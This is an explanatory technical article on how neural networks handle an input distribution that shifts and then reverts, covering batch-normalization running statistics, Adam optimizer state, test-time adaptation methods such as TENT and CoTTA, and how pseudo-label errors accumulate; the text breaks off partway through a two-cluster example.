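# How neural networks respond when their input distribution shifts abruptly and then reverts

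## What a shift and return is, and what a network carries through it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. People usually train a network on a fixed dataset and then use it on inputs that keep arriving. When the new inputs differ in kind from the training data, the network's error tends to rise. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Early studies of how a deployed network might adapt to it mostly assumed that the new conditions would last, but conditions often revert, as when fog lifts or night ends.

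A car with a camera drives into fog and later comes out again. A network trained on pictures taken in clear daylight assigns every pixel of the camera's images to a class such as road or pedestrian. In *Online Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation in Ever-Changing Conditions*, Panagiotakopoulos, Dovesi and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this by adding artificial fog to street photographs. They scored the network by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged. A perfect score is 100. The network scored 64.9 in clear air and 25.2 in fog that cut visibility to 75 metres.

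If the network is left unchanged, it will score 64.9 again after the fog clears. If it adapts during the fog, it may score higher there, but its score in clear air afterwards is no longer certain. The same group's rain experiment shows both effects. In the heaviest rain, the unchanged network scored 18.5, while a version trained on targets from its own most recently adapted copy scored 41.2. Both had scored 64.5 in clear weather before the rain, but the adapted version scored only 53.3 when clear weather returned.

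### The A-B-A stream

At each moment, a data stream has a joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and correct answers y. In an A-B-A stream, this distribution is A at time t₁, a different distribution B at a later time t₂, and A again at a still later time t₃. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly this definition for forecasting problems such as seasonal electricity demand. *AiGAS-dEVL-RC* (Arostegi, Bilbao and colleagues, 2025) adds that a change is abrupt when the distribution at the moment of change already differs from the one a single step earlier. Both papers use the term recurring or recurrent "concept drift", but the data-stream field applies "concept drift" to several sorts of change, so narrower terms are useful.

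Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency or appearance, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Fog is the standard example, since a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian. Under concept shift, the correct answer changes. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), gives the example of road-surface features that mean "safe" when the road is dry and "unsafe" when it is wet.

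Under concept shift, no fixed mapping can be right in both A and B, because the same input needs two different answers. A network that has fully learned B will therefore be wrong when A returns, until something switches it back. Covariate shift doesn't create this conflict. When Panagiotakopoulos and colleagues trained a network with correct labels on clear weather and every rain intensity together, it scored 64.5 in clear weather and 58.2 in the heaviest rain. A network trained only on the heaviest rain scored 48.9 in clear weather. So one set of weights can serve both conditions, and a drop in score after the rain stops comes from how the network adapted rather than from the rain itself.

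Pure concept shift also leaves the input distribution unchanged, so a method that receives only unlabeled inputs cannot detect it. Nearly all the label-free work that Maharana and colleagues survey deals with covariate shift.

Neither kind of shift is always more damaging. In a teaching example from *The problem of changing data distributions*, Solodzhuk, Mao and Lindsay fit a small network to predict fruit prices from the day of the year, using only summer days. Its R² is 1.00 on summer days (1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than predicting the average price, and negative means worse). R² falls to −9.42 on autumn days, which lie outside the range of the training inputs, but only to 0.74 when the summer deliveries move by two days, which is a concept shift.

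Most of the measurements come from image-corruption benchmarks. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-10-C contains its 10,000 test images under 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. ImageNet-C does the same with the larger ImageNet collection. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) report that a network trained on clean images had an average accuracy across corruptions of 86.90% at the mildest severity and 56.49% at the harshest. Results vary widely by corruption, and at the harshest severity *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) reports error rates of 9.3% for changed brightness, 26.0% for fog and 72.9% for impulse noise.

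The usual test stream built from these images is abrupt. It shows 10,000 images of one corruption (5,000 for ImageNet-C), then switches to the next without notice. A gradual stream ramps the severity up and down instead. Wang and colleagues tested both with TENT, a method from *Tent* (2020) that adjusts a small set of weights to make the network's predictions more confident. In the abrupt stream, TENT had 20.7% error, against 43.5% for the unadapted network. In the gradual stream, it had 30.7% against 24.8%, so adapting was worse than doing nothing. These results don't support the idea that gradual change is easier for a network that adjusts itself. However, the gradual stream was also far longer, with nine severity stages per corruption instead of one, and its length may explain the higher error more than the gradual change does.

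TENT is a form of test-time adaptation, which means updating a deployed network using the unlabeled inputs it receives. Tests of such methods often include a return to an earlier distribution, A. This may be the source distribution, on which the network was originally trained, as when the car leaves the fog. It may also be a shifted condition the network has encountered before, as when the car enters fog for a second time after a night drive.

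Many benchmarks test only a return to an earlier shifted condition, not to the original distribution. Wang and colleagues took a network trained on clear-weather streets and tested it on fog, night, rain and snow, repeating the sequence ten times with no clear weather in between. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) gives the example of a surveillance camera that meets the same lighting every day. Its stream also cycles through shifted conditions, and one test repeats CIFAR-10-C twenty times. Guha Majumdar and Saha's stream repeats corruptions and never includes a clean image.

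Good results on repeated fog do not guarantee good results on clear air. CoTTA, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, was impressively stable in fog, scoring 70.9 mIoU in the first round and 70.8 in the tenth, but their experiment has no clear-weather score for comparison. The two kinds of return also differ in their remedies, because a saved copy of the original weights is known to suit the source distribution, A, while there may be no saved copy that suits an earlier fog bank.

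### Where the past can stay

Carried-over state is anything that past inputs have changed and that affects later outputs. A network can hold it in five places.

The weights are the obvious one. Training by gradient descent starts from a loss L, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on a batch of inputs. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Each step moves every weight slightly the other way:

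θ ← θ − η∇L(x; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. With labels, L compares outputs with correct answers. A deployed network usually has none, and one substitute is the pseudo-label: the network's own prediction, treated as though it were correct. A wrong pseudo-label trains the network toward its own mistake.

Normalization statistics are less conspicuous. Many networks rescale their internal signals by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Batch normalization, common in image networks, computes both from each batch during training and also keeps a long-run estimate for later use. The estimate is an exponential moving average, which blends each new value x into the running value m:

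m ← (1 − α)m + αx

In an exponential moving average, a value that arrived k steps ago has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ. If conditions change, the share of the average that still comes from before the change is (1 − α)ᵏ after k steps. With α = 0.1, that share falls to about a half after 7 steps and a tenth after 22, but it never reaches zero. Wang and colleagues and Hoang and colleagues average network weights in the same way. Both keep a "teacher" network whose weights are a moving average of those of a faster-changing "student", and the teacher supplies the pseudo-labels.

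The optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into steps, often has its own state. Adam, which both Wang et al. and Guha Majumdar and Saha use, keeps one moving average of past gradients and another of their squares. At its default settings, it gives each new gradient a weight of 0.1 in the first average and its square a weight of 0.001 in the second. After a return, gradients from B therefore still affect the direction of each step for the first few updates and the step sizes for hundreds more. Restoring the old weights without also restoring the optimizer's state does not restore the old system.

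A recurrent network computes its internal state from its previous state and the current input, so it carries a summary of the past forward without changing its weights. A language model does the same with its context, the text it is currently processing, except that the context holds the earlier text itself until that text drops out as new text is added.

Stored examples are the fifth place. Hoang and colleagues describe a memory bank that keeps a class-balanced selection of inputs from the stream for use in later training steps. Just after a return, it still holds images from B. Panagiotakopoulos and colleagues instead fill their buffer with source images before deployment and never change it, so it pulls the weights toward A throughout.

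A network can also adapt without using any of these. One simple method, BN-adapt, computes new normalization statistics from each batch and then discards them. Wang and colleagues measured it at 62.3 mIoU in fog in the first, fourth, seventh and tenth rounds. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's stream, it scored 72.46% on Gaussian noise both the first time and again after 160 batches of other corruptions. Problems can outlast B only if the network carries something forward from it.

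### Five measurements on one curve

Five quantities can be read from a plot of error against time through an A-B-A stream with a second period of B added at the end. The right-hand column illustrates them with an invented run, which begins with a classifier whose error rises from 5% in clear air to 30% when fog arrives, then falls as it adapts.

| Measurement | Definition | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
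| Drop at the shift | Error just after B begins, minus error on A before | 30% − 5% = 25 points |
| Recovery time in B | Steps after the shift until error falls below a stated level and stays there | 200 batches to get below 15% |
| Aftereffect | Error on A just after the return that was absent before the shift and is caused by adaptation to B | 12% − 5% = 7 points |
| Recovery time in A | The same count of steps, starting from the return | 80 batches to get below 6% |
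| Savings | The amount by which relearning B is faster at the second exposure | 50 batches in place of 200, so 150 saved |

Both recovery times depend on the chosen level, and a network that never gets below that level has no finite recovery time. Theorists use a related formal concept, recovery complexity, which bears on whether adapting is worthwhile. The word "aftereffect" comes from research on people, who misreach for a while after taking off glasses that displaced their view.

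The definition of an aftereffect includes a cause, which a rise in error alone does not establish, since the later stretch of A might simply contain harder images. The best check is to run the same method on the same images with and without the carried-over state. Wang and colleagues' results allow this comparison, but only for a near-return. Changed brightness comes after ten other corruptions in their CIFAR-10-C stream, and it is the closest of them to clean images because it barely raises the untouched network's error. TENT's error rate on these images was 12.2%, compared with 7.9% when the original weights were restored at every change of corruption. The 4.3-point gap must come from what the earlier corruptions left behind, and it was enough to raise TENT's error above the untouched network's 9.3%.

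Averages can hide a brief aftereffect. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2023) uses a stream unusually well suited to looking for one, which alternates abruptly between clear weather and 200, 100 and 75 mm of rain. A network that kept training throughout scored 72.9, 73.6, 73.0 and 73.4 mIoU on the four clear segments, which rules out any sizeable lasting damage. But each figure covers 2,975 frames, so a drop in accuracy over the first 50, under 2% of the segment, would hardly change it. Panagiotakopoulos and colleagues have a similar limitation because they test the network after each pass through a condition. Their 53.3 for the return to clear weather therefore measures an error that persisted, not performance on the first clear frames.

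Savings can appear only on a second exposure to B, and the evidence for them is suggestive. Panagiotakopoulos and colleagues moved one network straight from clear weather into the heaviest rain, and it failed to adapt. A second network had already been through a slowly building storm and back, and its clear-weather score had returned to about its starting level (64.8 against 64.5). It coped with the sudden downpour in a single pass. This fits the definition well, because the clear-weather score showed no sign of what the network had kept.

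Guha Majumdar and Saha's figures may also show savings, but the evidence is weak. TENT scored 74.37% on its first block of Gaussian noise and 76.37% on its second. BN-adapt's scores on the two blocks were identical, which suggests that the images were repeated and TENT had already trained on them. The first noise block also opened the stream, before TENT had adapted to any data. On motion blur, the other corruption that recurred, the gain was 0.15 points.

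### Why a frozen network recovers exactly

A frozen network is one whose weights and stored statistics do not change after training. If it also has no memory of earlier inputs, its output is a fixed function f(x) of the current input. Its expected error is then the average of a fixed penalty on f(x) and the answer y over the joint distribution of (x, y). That distribution is A at both t₁ and t₃, so the expected error is the same at both times, regardless of how long B lasted or how badly the network did during it. This also holds for concept shift, because the argument requires only that the joint distribution of inputs and answers return to A.

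A frozen network gives the same answers on the same images, so the agreement among published tables is mainly a check on bookkeeping. Wang and colleagues' frozen network scored 69.1, 40.3, 59.7 and 57.8 in fog, night, rain and snow, with identical scores in every round they report. Four years later, Guha Majumdar and Saha tested what appears to be the same downloadable CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues had used. They got 27.08% accuracy on the harshest impulse noise, which matches the 72.9% error reported earlier.

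With fresh images from A, the equality holds for the expected error, but individual measurements vary. At a true error of 10%, a measurement from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two measurements is not evidence of an aftereffect. The condition about memory also excludes networks that have fixed weights but take their normalization statistics from the current batch. If a batch contains both foggy and clear frames, the foggy frames alter the predictions for the clear ones, though only within that batch.

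Forecasting is a harder case. A forecaster of the kind that Zhan and colleagues describe predicts the next values of a series from a look-back window of the last L values. If its weights are frozen, L covers seven days, and a period of unusual demand has just ended, the forecaster's input is still full of values from B even though demand has returned to A.

A simple example is a forecaster that predicts tomorrow's demand as the mean of the last seven days. Suppose demand is 100 in A and 130 in B. On the first day of the return, the window holds seven days of B, so the forecast is 130 and the error is 30. The next day, one value of 100 has entered the window and the error is 25.7. The error keeps falling by about 4.3 a day and reaches zero on the eighth day. This network has no adjustable parameters, yet it makes errors on A after the return that it did not make before the shift.

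The claim still holds, provided that the distribution of the network's whole input returns, and here that input is a week-long window. On the first day of the return, the forecaster still receives a window of pure B, and for the next six days it receives windows that mix B with A. A real network might do worse on these mixtures than on pure B if its training data contained none. Once the window contains only A, the argument applies again and recovery is exact. Whether to call the error in between an aftereffect is partly a matter of taste, since no parameter adapted, but a forecaster that estimates the current level of demand from its window is adapting in the ordinary sense.

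The window limits how long B can affect this kind of memory. With an exponential moving average at α = 0.1 instead of the seven-day mean, the error is still 14.3 on the eighth day, drops below 3 only after 22 days of A, and never quite vanishes. A recurrent network with frozen weights has no general time limit either, because its state can depend on the entire past. How fast B's effect on the state fades depends on the weights learned in training.

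## Running averages: slow adjustment and errors after the return

Running averages are the easiest kind of carried-over state to study, because a short formula gives their value at any moment. We can use it to calculate how slowly a network adjusts to B, how large an error it makes when A returns, and how long that error lasts. The running averages that matter most in practice are the statistics that batch normalization keeps and the averages of past gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps.

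### How batch normalization works

An image network turns a picture into a set of channels. Each channel records how strongly one feature, such as an edge at a certain angle, appears at each position. A batch-normalization layer handles every channel separately. For each training batch, it does four things:

1. It takes the mean μ and variance σ² of the channel's values over all images in the batch and all positions in them.
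2. It subtracts μ from each value and divides by √(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
3. It multiplies the result by a weight γ and adds a weight β. Gradient descent sets both.
4. It updates a stored mean and a stored variance as exponential moving averages, in which the newest batch has weight m.

*Overcoming Recency Bias of Normalization Statistics in Continual Learning* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.1 as the usual update rate m. Software libraries call this rate "momentum", which is confusing because in an optimizer momentum is the share of the past that is kept. The stored values don't affect the layer's output during training. They are used in deployment, when the output for one image should not depend on the other images in its batch.

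By default, the deployed layer uses fixed stored statistics, as in a frozen network. It can instead use the mean and variance of the current batch, as BN-adapt does, or keep updating its running averages on the incoming data (step 4) and normalize with those.

The choice matters because later layers learned from centred, evenly scaled signals. If fog raises a channel's mean and the layer still subtracts the clear-weather mean, every value in that channel reaches the next layer too high. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) found in *AcTTA* that TENT cut a CIFAR-10 network's error on the harshest corruptions from 43.52% to 18.51%. As Maharana and colleagues explain, TENT normalizes with the current batch's statistics and also adjusts γ and β. The statistics probably account for most of the gain, because BN-adapt, which changes only the statistics, came within two points of TENT's accuracy on the first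 block of Gaussian noise in Guha Majumdar and Saha's stream.

### The lag, and the opposite error after the return

Suppose a channel's mean is 0 in A and d in B, and the layer keeps a running average. After n batches of B, a share (1 − m)ⁿ of that average still dates from before the shift, so the remaining error is

d(1 − m)ⁿ

and the stored mean has moved by d(1 − (1 − m)ⁿ). When A returns, the true mean drops back to 0 at once, but the stored mean does not. On the first batch of A, the layer therefore subtracts too much, by

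d(1 − (1 − m)ⁿ)

and each further batch of A multiplies this error by (1 − m).

With m = 0.1 and n = 10, (1 − m)ⁿ is 0.35. The table shows how far the channel's values are above (+) or below (−) where they should be.

| Statistics in use | After 10 batches of B | First batch after the return | 10 batches later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed source statistics | +d | 0 | 0 |
| Running average, m = 0.1 | +0.35d | −0.65d | −0.23d |
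| Current batch | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The −0.65d is an aftereffect, since only the adaptation to B could have produced it. It is also an overcorrection, because the layer is subtracting a shift that A does not contain. (If the layer updates its average before normalizing each batch, the first error is 0.59d, but nothing else about the argument changes.)

The remaining error at the end of B and the error at the start of A always add up to d, because the distance the average has moved toward B becomes its error when A returns. Changing m changes how the error is split between the two, but not the total. At m = 0.01, ten batches of B leave an error of 0.90d, and the return to A starts with an error of 0.10d.

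Recovery time has a limit no matter how long B lasted, because the error can never start above d. At m = 0.1, the error takes 7 batches to fall below 0.05d after one batch of B, 25 after ten, and at most 29 after a B of any length.

The stored variance lags in the same way. If fog halves the spread of a channel's values, their variance falls from 1 to 0.25. After ten batches of B, the stored variance is 0.51. When clear images return, the layer divides by the square root of that, 0.72, instead of by 1, so the spread of the normalized values is 1.4 times too large.

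The formula is exact only for the first normalization layer and for batches large enough that sampling noise is negligible. Deeper layers receive signals that earlier layers have already normalized, so the gap their averages must close keeps changing while the earlier averages move. An offset in a channel also does not always cause a wrong answer, because a classifier may tolerate a small offset and fail badly on a large one.

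Weighting all past batches equally, instead of favouring recent ones, increases the error after the return. If the average counts the source statistics as one batch, it has moved 0.91d after ten batches of B, and ten batches after the return it is still off by 0.48d, about twice the exponential average's error. Equal weighting suits a different problem, in which a network learns several tasks in turn and must afterwards handle all of them. Lyu and colleagues prove that under an exponential average the weight of each past task shrinks exponentially with the number of batches since. They also point to earlier experiments in which equal weighting did no better, perhaps because statistics gathered early no longer describe a network whose weights have since changed. Their own method falls between the two averages and also changes how the layer normalizes during training. It improved accuracy by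 up to 7.68% on CIFAR-10 when the network saw the classes in groups and each image only once.

### Why current-batch statistics are not always better

Statistics from the current batch have no lag because the layer discards them after use. According to *DELTA* (2023), Nado and colleagues (2020) showed that these statistics can improve accuracy under shift. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that they also improve calibration, meaning how well a network's confidence matches how often it is right. However, they depend on a large batch drawn from one condition and balanced across classes.

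Statistics estimated from small batches are noisy. If each image contributed one independent value to a channel, the mean of 64 images would have a standard error of 0.125σ and the mean of 4 images 0.5σ, which could easily exceed the shift. Kim and colleagues tested TENT at several batch sizes on CIFAR-100-C, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. At the lowest learning rate, where changes to γ and β should matter least, the error was 38.61% with batches of 128, 41.54% with 16 and 57.37% with 4. At ten times that learning rate, the error fell to 35.25% with batches of 128 but rose to 87.80% with batches of 4, because noisy statistics also affect the label-free weight updates.

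When a batch mixes conditions, its mean matches none of them. If half the images are foggy and half are clear, the mean is d/2, so the foggy images come out d/2 too high and the clear ones d/2 too low. One such batch at the moment of the return does little harm, but a server that pools images from many cameras may receive only mixed batches.

Class imbalance causes a different problem, because the normalization layer removes information that the classifier needs. For example, a channel might have the value 1 when a pedestrian is present and 0 otherwise. If a tenth of the training images contain pedestrians, the channel's usual mean is 0.1, and subtracting it leaves 0.9 for images with pedestrians. In a batch where every image contains a pedestrian, the mean is 1, so subtraction turns every value into 0 and removes the evidence of pedestrians. This is a practical problem because consecutive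 video frames tend to show the same kinds of object. *NOTE* (2022), an early attempt to handle such streams, uses statistics from each image separately.

These weaknesses may explain why BN-adapt, although stable, scored about seven points lower than the frozen network on Wang and colleagues' images of foggy streets.

A running average reduces the noise but brings back the lag. If batches are independent, the variance of the average settles at m/(2 − m) times that of a single batch. At m = 0.1 this is 1/19, so a running average over batches of 4 is about as steady as a single batch of 76. In DELTA's experiments on CIFAR-100-C, the current-batch statistics fluctuated dramatically and were inaccurate in most batches. A moving average over test batches made them steadier and raised BN-adapt's accuracy. Accuracy was measured on corrupted images, so these results show the benefit during B but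 not the harm after clean images return.

### Mixing statistics and changing the update rate

Another approach blends the fixed source statistics with those of the current batch. Maharana and colleagues describe a version by Schneider and colleagues (2020) in which the mean becomes

μ = (N₀μ_source + n_t μ_batch) / (N₀ + n_t)

where n_t is the number of test images and N₀ is a constant that the user chooses. With N₀ = 16 and n_t = 64, the current batch gets a weight of 0.8. During B, the layer then leaves 0.2d uncorrected however long B lasts. When the source distribution returns, both terms describe A, so their blend does too, and there is no aftereffect in the mean. This is a good bargain for short shifts, although the advantage disappears if the stream returns to an earlier fog bank and not to clear air, since the source statistics are then wrong on both visits.

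The best weight depends on how large the shift is and how noisy the batch is. If σ²/N is the variance of the batch mean, a weight w on the current batch gives an expected squared error of

(1 − w)²d² + w²σ²/N

which is smallest at w = d²/(d² + σ²/N). For a shift of half a standard deviation, the best weight is 0.94 with 64 independent values and 0.5 with four. After a return to the source, d is zero and the best weight is zero. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (2025) develops a more exact theory of the same choice, which also allows for skewed distributions.

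A deployed network has no access to d, so it has to estimate it. *AR-TTA* (2023) gives the current batch more weight when its statistics are far from the source statistics, and it smooths that weight with an exponential moving average. The smoothing makes the weight lag, but not the mean. After a return to the source, the weight stays too high for a while, which adds noise but no systematic offset. The lag does more harm at the start of B, because the weight is still low when the correction matters most.

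Another option is to keep a running average and vary its rate. A rate that shrinks with time works well for one lasting shift, but it makes adjusting to the return slower than the original adjustment. Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, instead raise the rate when a new batch differs more from the running statistics. They measure this difference with the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and divide it by the largest value so far to get a rate between 0 and 1. They use the resulting averages to detect a change of conditions and reset the network's weights, but the rule would also shorten the lag if the layer normalized with those averages.

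When two distributions have the same variance, the KL divergence between them grows with the square of the distance between their means. For a shift as large as any seen before, the rate is 1 and the average moves to the new mean in one batch, both on entering B and on returning to A. For a shift half that size, the rate is only 0.25 on the first batch and 0.14 on the second, so the average still adjusts slowly after smaller shifts. A batch made up mostly of one class could also be mistaken for a change of conditions.

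### Normalization that carries nothing over

Some normalization methods avoid the problem by computing statistics separately for each input. Layer normalization takes the mean and variance over all channels of a single input. Instance normalization takes them over the positions in one channel of a single image. Neither stores a running average, and both do the same calculation in training and deployment. As soon as A returns, a feed-forward network that uses either method therefore gives each input the same output it would have given before the shift, as long as its weights stay fixed.

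If fog adds d to every position in one channel, instance normalization removes all of it from the first foggy image onward. Layer normalization's mean shifts by only d/C, where C is the number of channels, so it leaves almost all of the change in place. But instance normalization also removes any real information in a channel's average level, such as how much of the image a texture covers.

Vision transformers, a common type of image network, normally use layer normalization but are still vulnerable to shifts. Kim and colleagues measured an error of 62.10% for one on ImageNet-C without adaptation. Since the network has no stored statistics to update, it has to change its weights to improve. TENT reduced the error to 53.85% by adjusting γ and β, and those changes remain when the inputs revert.

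### The same effect in the Adam optimizer

Adam divides by a running average too, but what it normalizes is the gradient. If u is its average of past gradients, v its average of their squares and η the learning rate, the step is

η · u/√v

If the gradient is constant, u equals the gradient and √v equals its size, so every step ηu/√v has size η, whether the gradient is large or small. When the gradient changes, both averages adjust gradually. At the default rates of 0.1 for u and 0.001 for v, v adjusts a hundred times more slowly than u.

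Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out what follows when a constant gradient suddenly becomes k times larger after long training. The size of the j-th step after the jump, as a multiple of η, is

(0.9ʲ + k(1 − 0.9ʲ)) / √(0.999ʲ + k²(1 − 0.999ʲ))

After a shift from A to B, Adam scales B's gradients using an estimate of gradient size that still partly reflects A. If the gradient jumps from 1 to 10, the first step is 1.8 times the normal size. Steps peak at 5.2 times normal around step 18 and are still 25% too large after 1,000 steps.

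If the gradient returns to 1, the error reverses. The first step is close to normal because u, which is still near 10, offsets the oversized denominator. After about 50 steps, u has settled but v has not, and steps shrink to about an eighth of their normal size. Step size takes roughly 3,000 steps to recover to half of normal. A shift of 1,000 steps therefore slows learning for several times as long as the shift lasted.

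Real gradients don't follow this pattern exactly. Ellis and colleagues measured agents learning to play a game and found that the gradient rose by about 29% when the training objective changed, then fell quickly. By the formula, a 29% rise gives a peak of about 1.27 times normal, well short of fivefold. The slow phase after a return also requires gradients to shrink, and they may not. A network that has learned B well may have a high loss on A when A comes back, and *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) notes that gradients tend to grow with the loss. In that case, the return would bring a second burst of large steps.

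Large jumps do occur, however. In the same 2023 paper, a network had perfectly memorized a set of labels for handwritten digits before the experimenters shuffled them. The loss rose suddenly, Adam's averages no longer matched the gradients, and training became unstable. Updating v faster and adding a larger constant to the denominator prevented the instability. The size of √v can matter even when the data do not change. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), the value of √v at which the training loss suddenly jumped was nearly proportional to the learning rate η, which suggests that η/√v has a safe upper limit.

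Giving both averages the same update rate removes the overshoot, because u can then never exceed √v. With both rates at 0.1, the step size in the example stays between 57% and 100% of normal after both the jump and the return. But Ellis and colleagues tried equal rates on two sets of games and found no improvement over the defaults.

### Resetting the optimizer at a shift

A simple response is to reset Adam's averages to zero when the data or the objective changes. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023) argued that old averages contaminate learning on a new objective, and reported that resetting them significantly improved the Rainbow agent's performance on Atari games.

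Ellis and colleagues found almost the opposite. They trained another Atari agent, DQN, whose objective changes at regular intervals, and compared three treatments at each change. Plain Adam reached 28.8% of human performance, and a full reset reached 23.5%. The best result, 65.7%, came from keeping both averages and resetting only the step counter, which Adam uses to correct for the fact that its averages start at zero. Restarting the counter makes Adam apply that correction again, which reduces the 5.2-fold peak in the example to 0.8 times the normal step. The disagreement about full resets may be due to tuning. Ellis and colleagues used different games and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. On Asadi and colleagues' games, their full reset roughly matched the published scores but still scored well below their plain Adam. These results make the case for discarding old gradients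 look weak, at least for agents whose successive objectives are closely related.

More recently, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026, *A Step Towards Forgetting*) studied when the stored gradients do harm in language models. They trained small models to classify the sentiment of film reviews for 600 updates, then to classify news topics for 128 more, and kept Adam's averages across the switch. They split each update into the part due to the current gradient and the part due to older ones, and estimated how much each part made the models stop giving the old answers. In one run, gradients left over from the sentiment task contributed 0.017 nats of loss, while news-task gradients at least five updates old contributed more than 5 nats. This is consistent with the leftover gradients making up only 15% of u after 18 updates. Resetting the averages at the switch would therefore have prevented almost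 none of the harm.

Resetting u later, at updates 8, 32 and 64, reduced the final loss on the old task in all six runs in which Ruscio and colleagues tried it with Adam. Part of the benefit may come from the model learning the new task more slowly. For the Pythia model, the reset lowered old-task loss by 0.127 nats after a fixed number of steps. When they compared versions that had learned the new task equally well, the reset lowered old-task loss by 0.026 nats at one level of learning and raised it by 0.004 at another.

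Stale averages also seem to be a minor cause of error when a network goes through many changes. Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, trained a small add-on to an image network on 100 tasks in a row. With plain Adam, its final average accuracy was 0.66%, which they attribute partly to Adam scaling its updates to suit the previous task. Their remedy keeps Adam's update rule but pulls the weights back toward their values at the end of the previous task, and it raised accuracy to 73.12%. The distance the weights moved evidently mattered a great deal, and correcting the optimizer's averages does not move them back.

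## Adapting the weights without labels: how errors build up

When a network updates its weights without labels, each update depends on predictions that earlier updates have already altered. Mistakes can therefore grow for as long as the stream lasts, and they may remain when A returns. By contrast, a stale running average does limited harm, because its error after A returns never exceeds the size of the shift and shrinks with every batch of A.

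### Lowering the entropy of predictions

Networks tend to become less confident when their inputs shift, and TENT tries to restore that confidence. It measures uncertainty by entropy. If the network gives class k the probability pₖ, the entropy of its prediction is

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. For each batch, TENT averages H over the images and then takes one gradient step on γ and β that lowers this average.

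With two classes, we can write the gradient in one line. Let z be the network's score in favour of the first class, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Then

dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p)

and a step that lowers H pushes z further in the direction it already points. The correct answer appears nowhere in this formula. If the network gives a foggy pedestrian a 70% probability of being a lamp post, the step raises that probability, just as it would if the object really were a lamp post. The push is strongest at a confidence of about 82% and is zero at 50%.

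TENT can still help because all images share the same γ and β. When most predictions in a batch are right, sharpening them tends to adjust γ and β so that some of the wrong ones are corrected too, but if the mistakes lean toward one class, the same step makes that class more likely for every image.

*CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) shows how corruption creates such a lean in vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. Gaussian noise made the images' internal features more alike, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.79 to 0.92, where 1 means they all point in the same direction. When features are nearly identical, the same class tends to rank first for all of them. Kang and Guo prove that if one class ranks first for every image in a batch, its average probability is at least e^(−H̄), where H̄ is the batch's average entropy, so lowering H̄ to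 0.1 pushes that probability above 90%. Real batches only approach this extreme case, but they drift in the same direction.

Kang and Guo saw both outcomes with CLIP, a widely used model of this type. TENT raised accuracy on the weather corruptions of CIFAR-10-C from 76.5% to 84.8% but lowered it on the noise corruptions from 44.7% to 24.0%. Average accuracy over all corruptions rose only from 61.2% to 62.0%. Kang and Guo restored the original weights whenever the corruption changed, so the drop under noise happened within 50 updates.

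### Training on a teacher's pseudo-labels

CoTTA uses its slowly averaged teacher to give the student a steadier training signal. Maharana and colleagues set out its update as follows:

1. The teacher predicts class probabilities for the batch. If the original network's confidence is low, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of each image.
2. The student takes a gradient step that brings its own predictions closer to the teacher's, by lowering the cross-entropy −Σ p_teacher log p_student.
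3. The teacher's weights move slightly toward the student's: θ_teacher ← 0.999 θ_teacher + 0.001 θ_student.

CoTTA also resets a few randomly chosen student weights to their original values. RoTTA (Yuan et al., 2023) is another teacher-student method, designed for streams in which consecutive images tend to share a class. It trains on a class-balanced memory bank and normalizes with running averages.

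Averaging smooths out a single bad batch, but it does not remove a recurring error. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, write the teacher's weights after n updates as 0.999ⁿ times the original weights plus a weighted sum of all past students' weights. With batches of 200, one pass through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C takes 750 updates, after which the original weights still make up 47% of the teacher. After 20 passes, they make up less than a millionth. The teacher is then an average of recent students, which learned from earlier versions of the teacher.

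Sójka and colleagues split each student update into the step that correct labels would have produced and a remainder due to wrong pseudo-labels. They argue that the remainder damages the teacher, which then produces worse pseudo-labels and a larger remainder. The algebra shows that this feedback loop can occur, but the remainders might also cancel out.

Their experiments, in which they trained with CoTTA's loss alone, without its other safeguards, are more convincing. They compared the averaged teacher with one whose weights never changed. On a single pass through ImageNet-C, accuracy was 27.3% with the averaged teacher and 28.8% with the fixed one. Over 20 passes, accuracy averaged 7.9% with the averaged teacher and 31.3% with the fixed one, while the unadapted network scored 18.0%. Slowing the averaging tenfold only delayed the drop in accuracy. In full CoTTA, the slower teacher beat the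 fixed one over 20 passes but had fallen well below it by 100 passes.

### A model with two clusters

Hoang and colleagues built a model of this feedback loop that is small enough to follow by hand. Each input is a single number. Class 0 has a mean of 0, class 1 has a mean of 2, both have a variance of 1, and they are equally common. The classifier stores a mean and a variance for each class and labels each input with the class under which it is more likely. It starts with the correct values, so its boundary between the classes is initially at 1.

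The experimenters then released 6,000 unlabeled inputs in batches of 10. After each batch, the classifier updated the stored mean of each class using the inputs it had just given that label:

new mean = 0.95 × old mean + 0.05 × mean of those inputs

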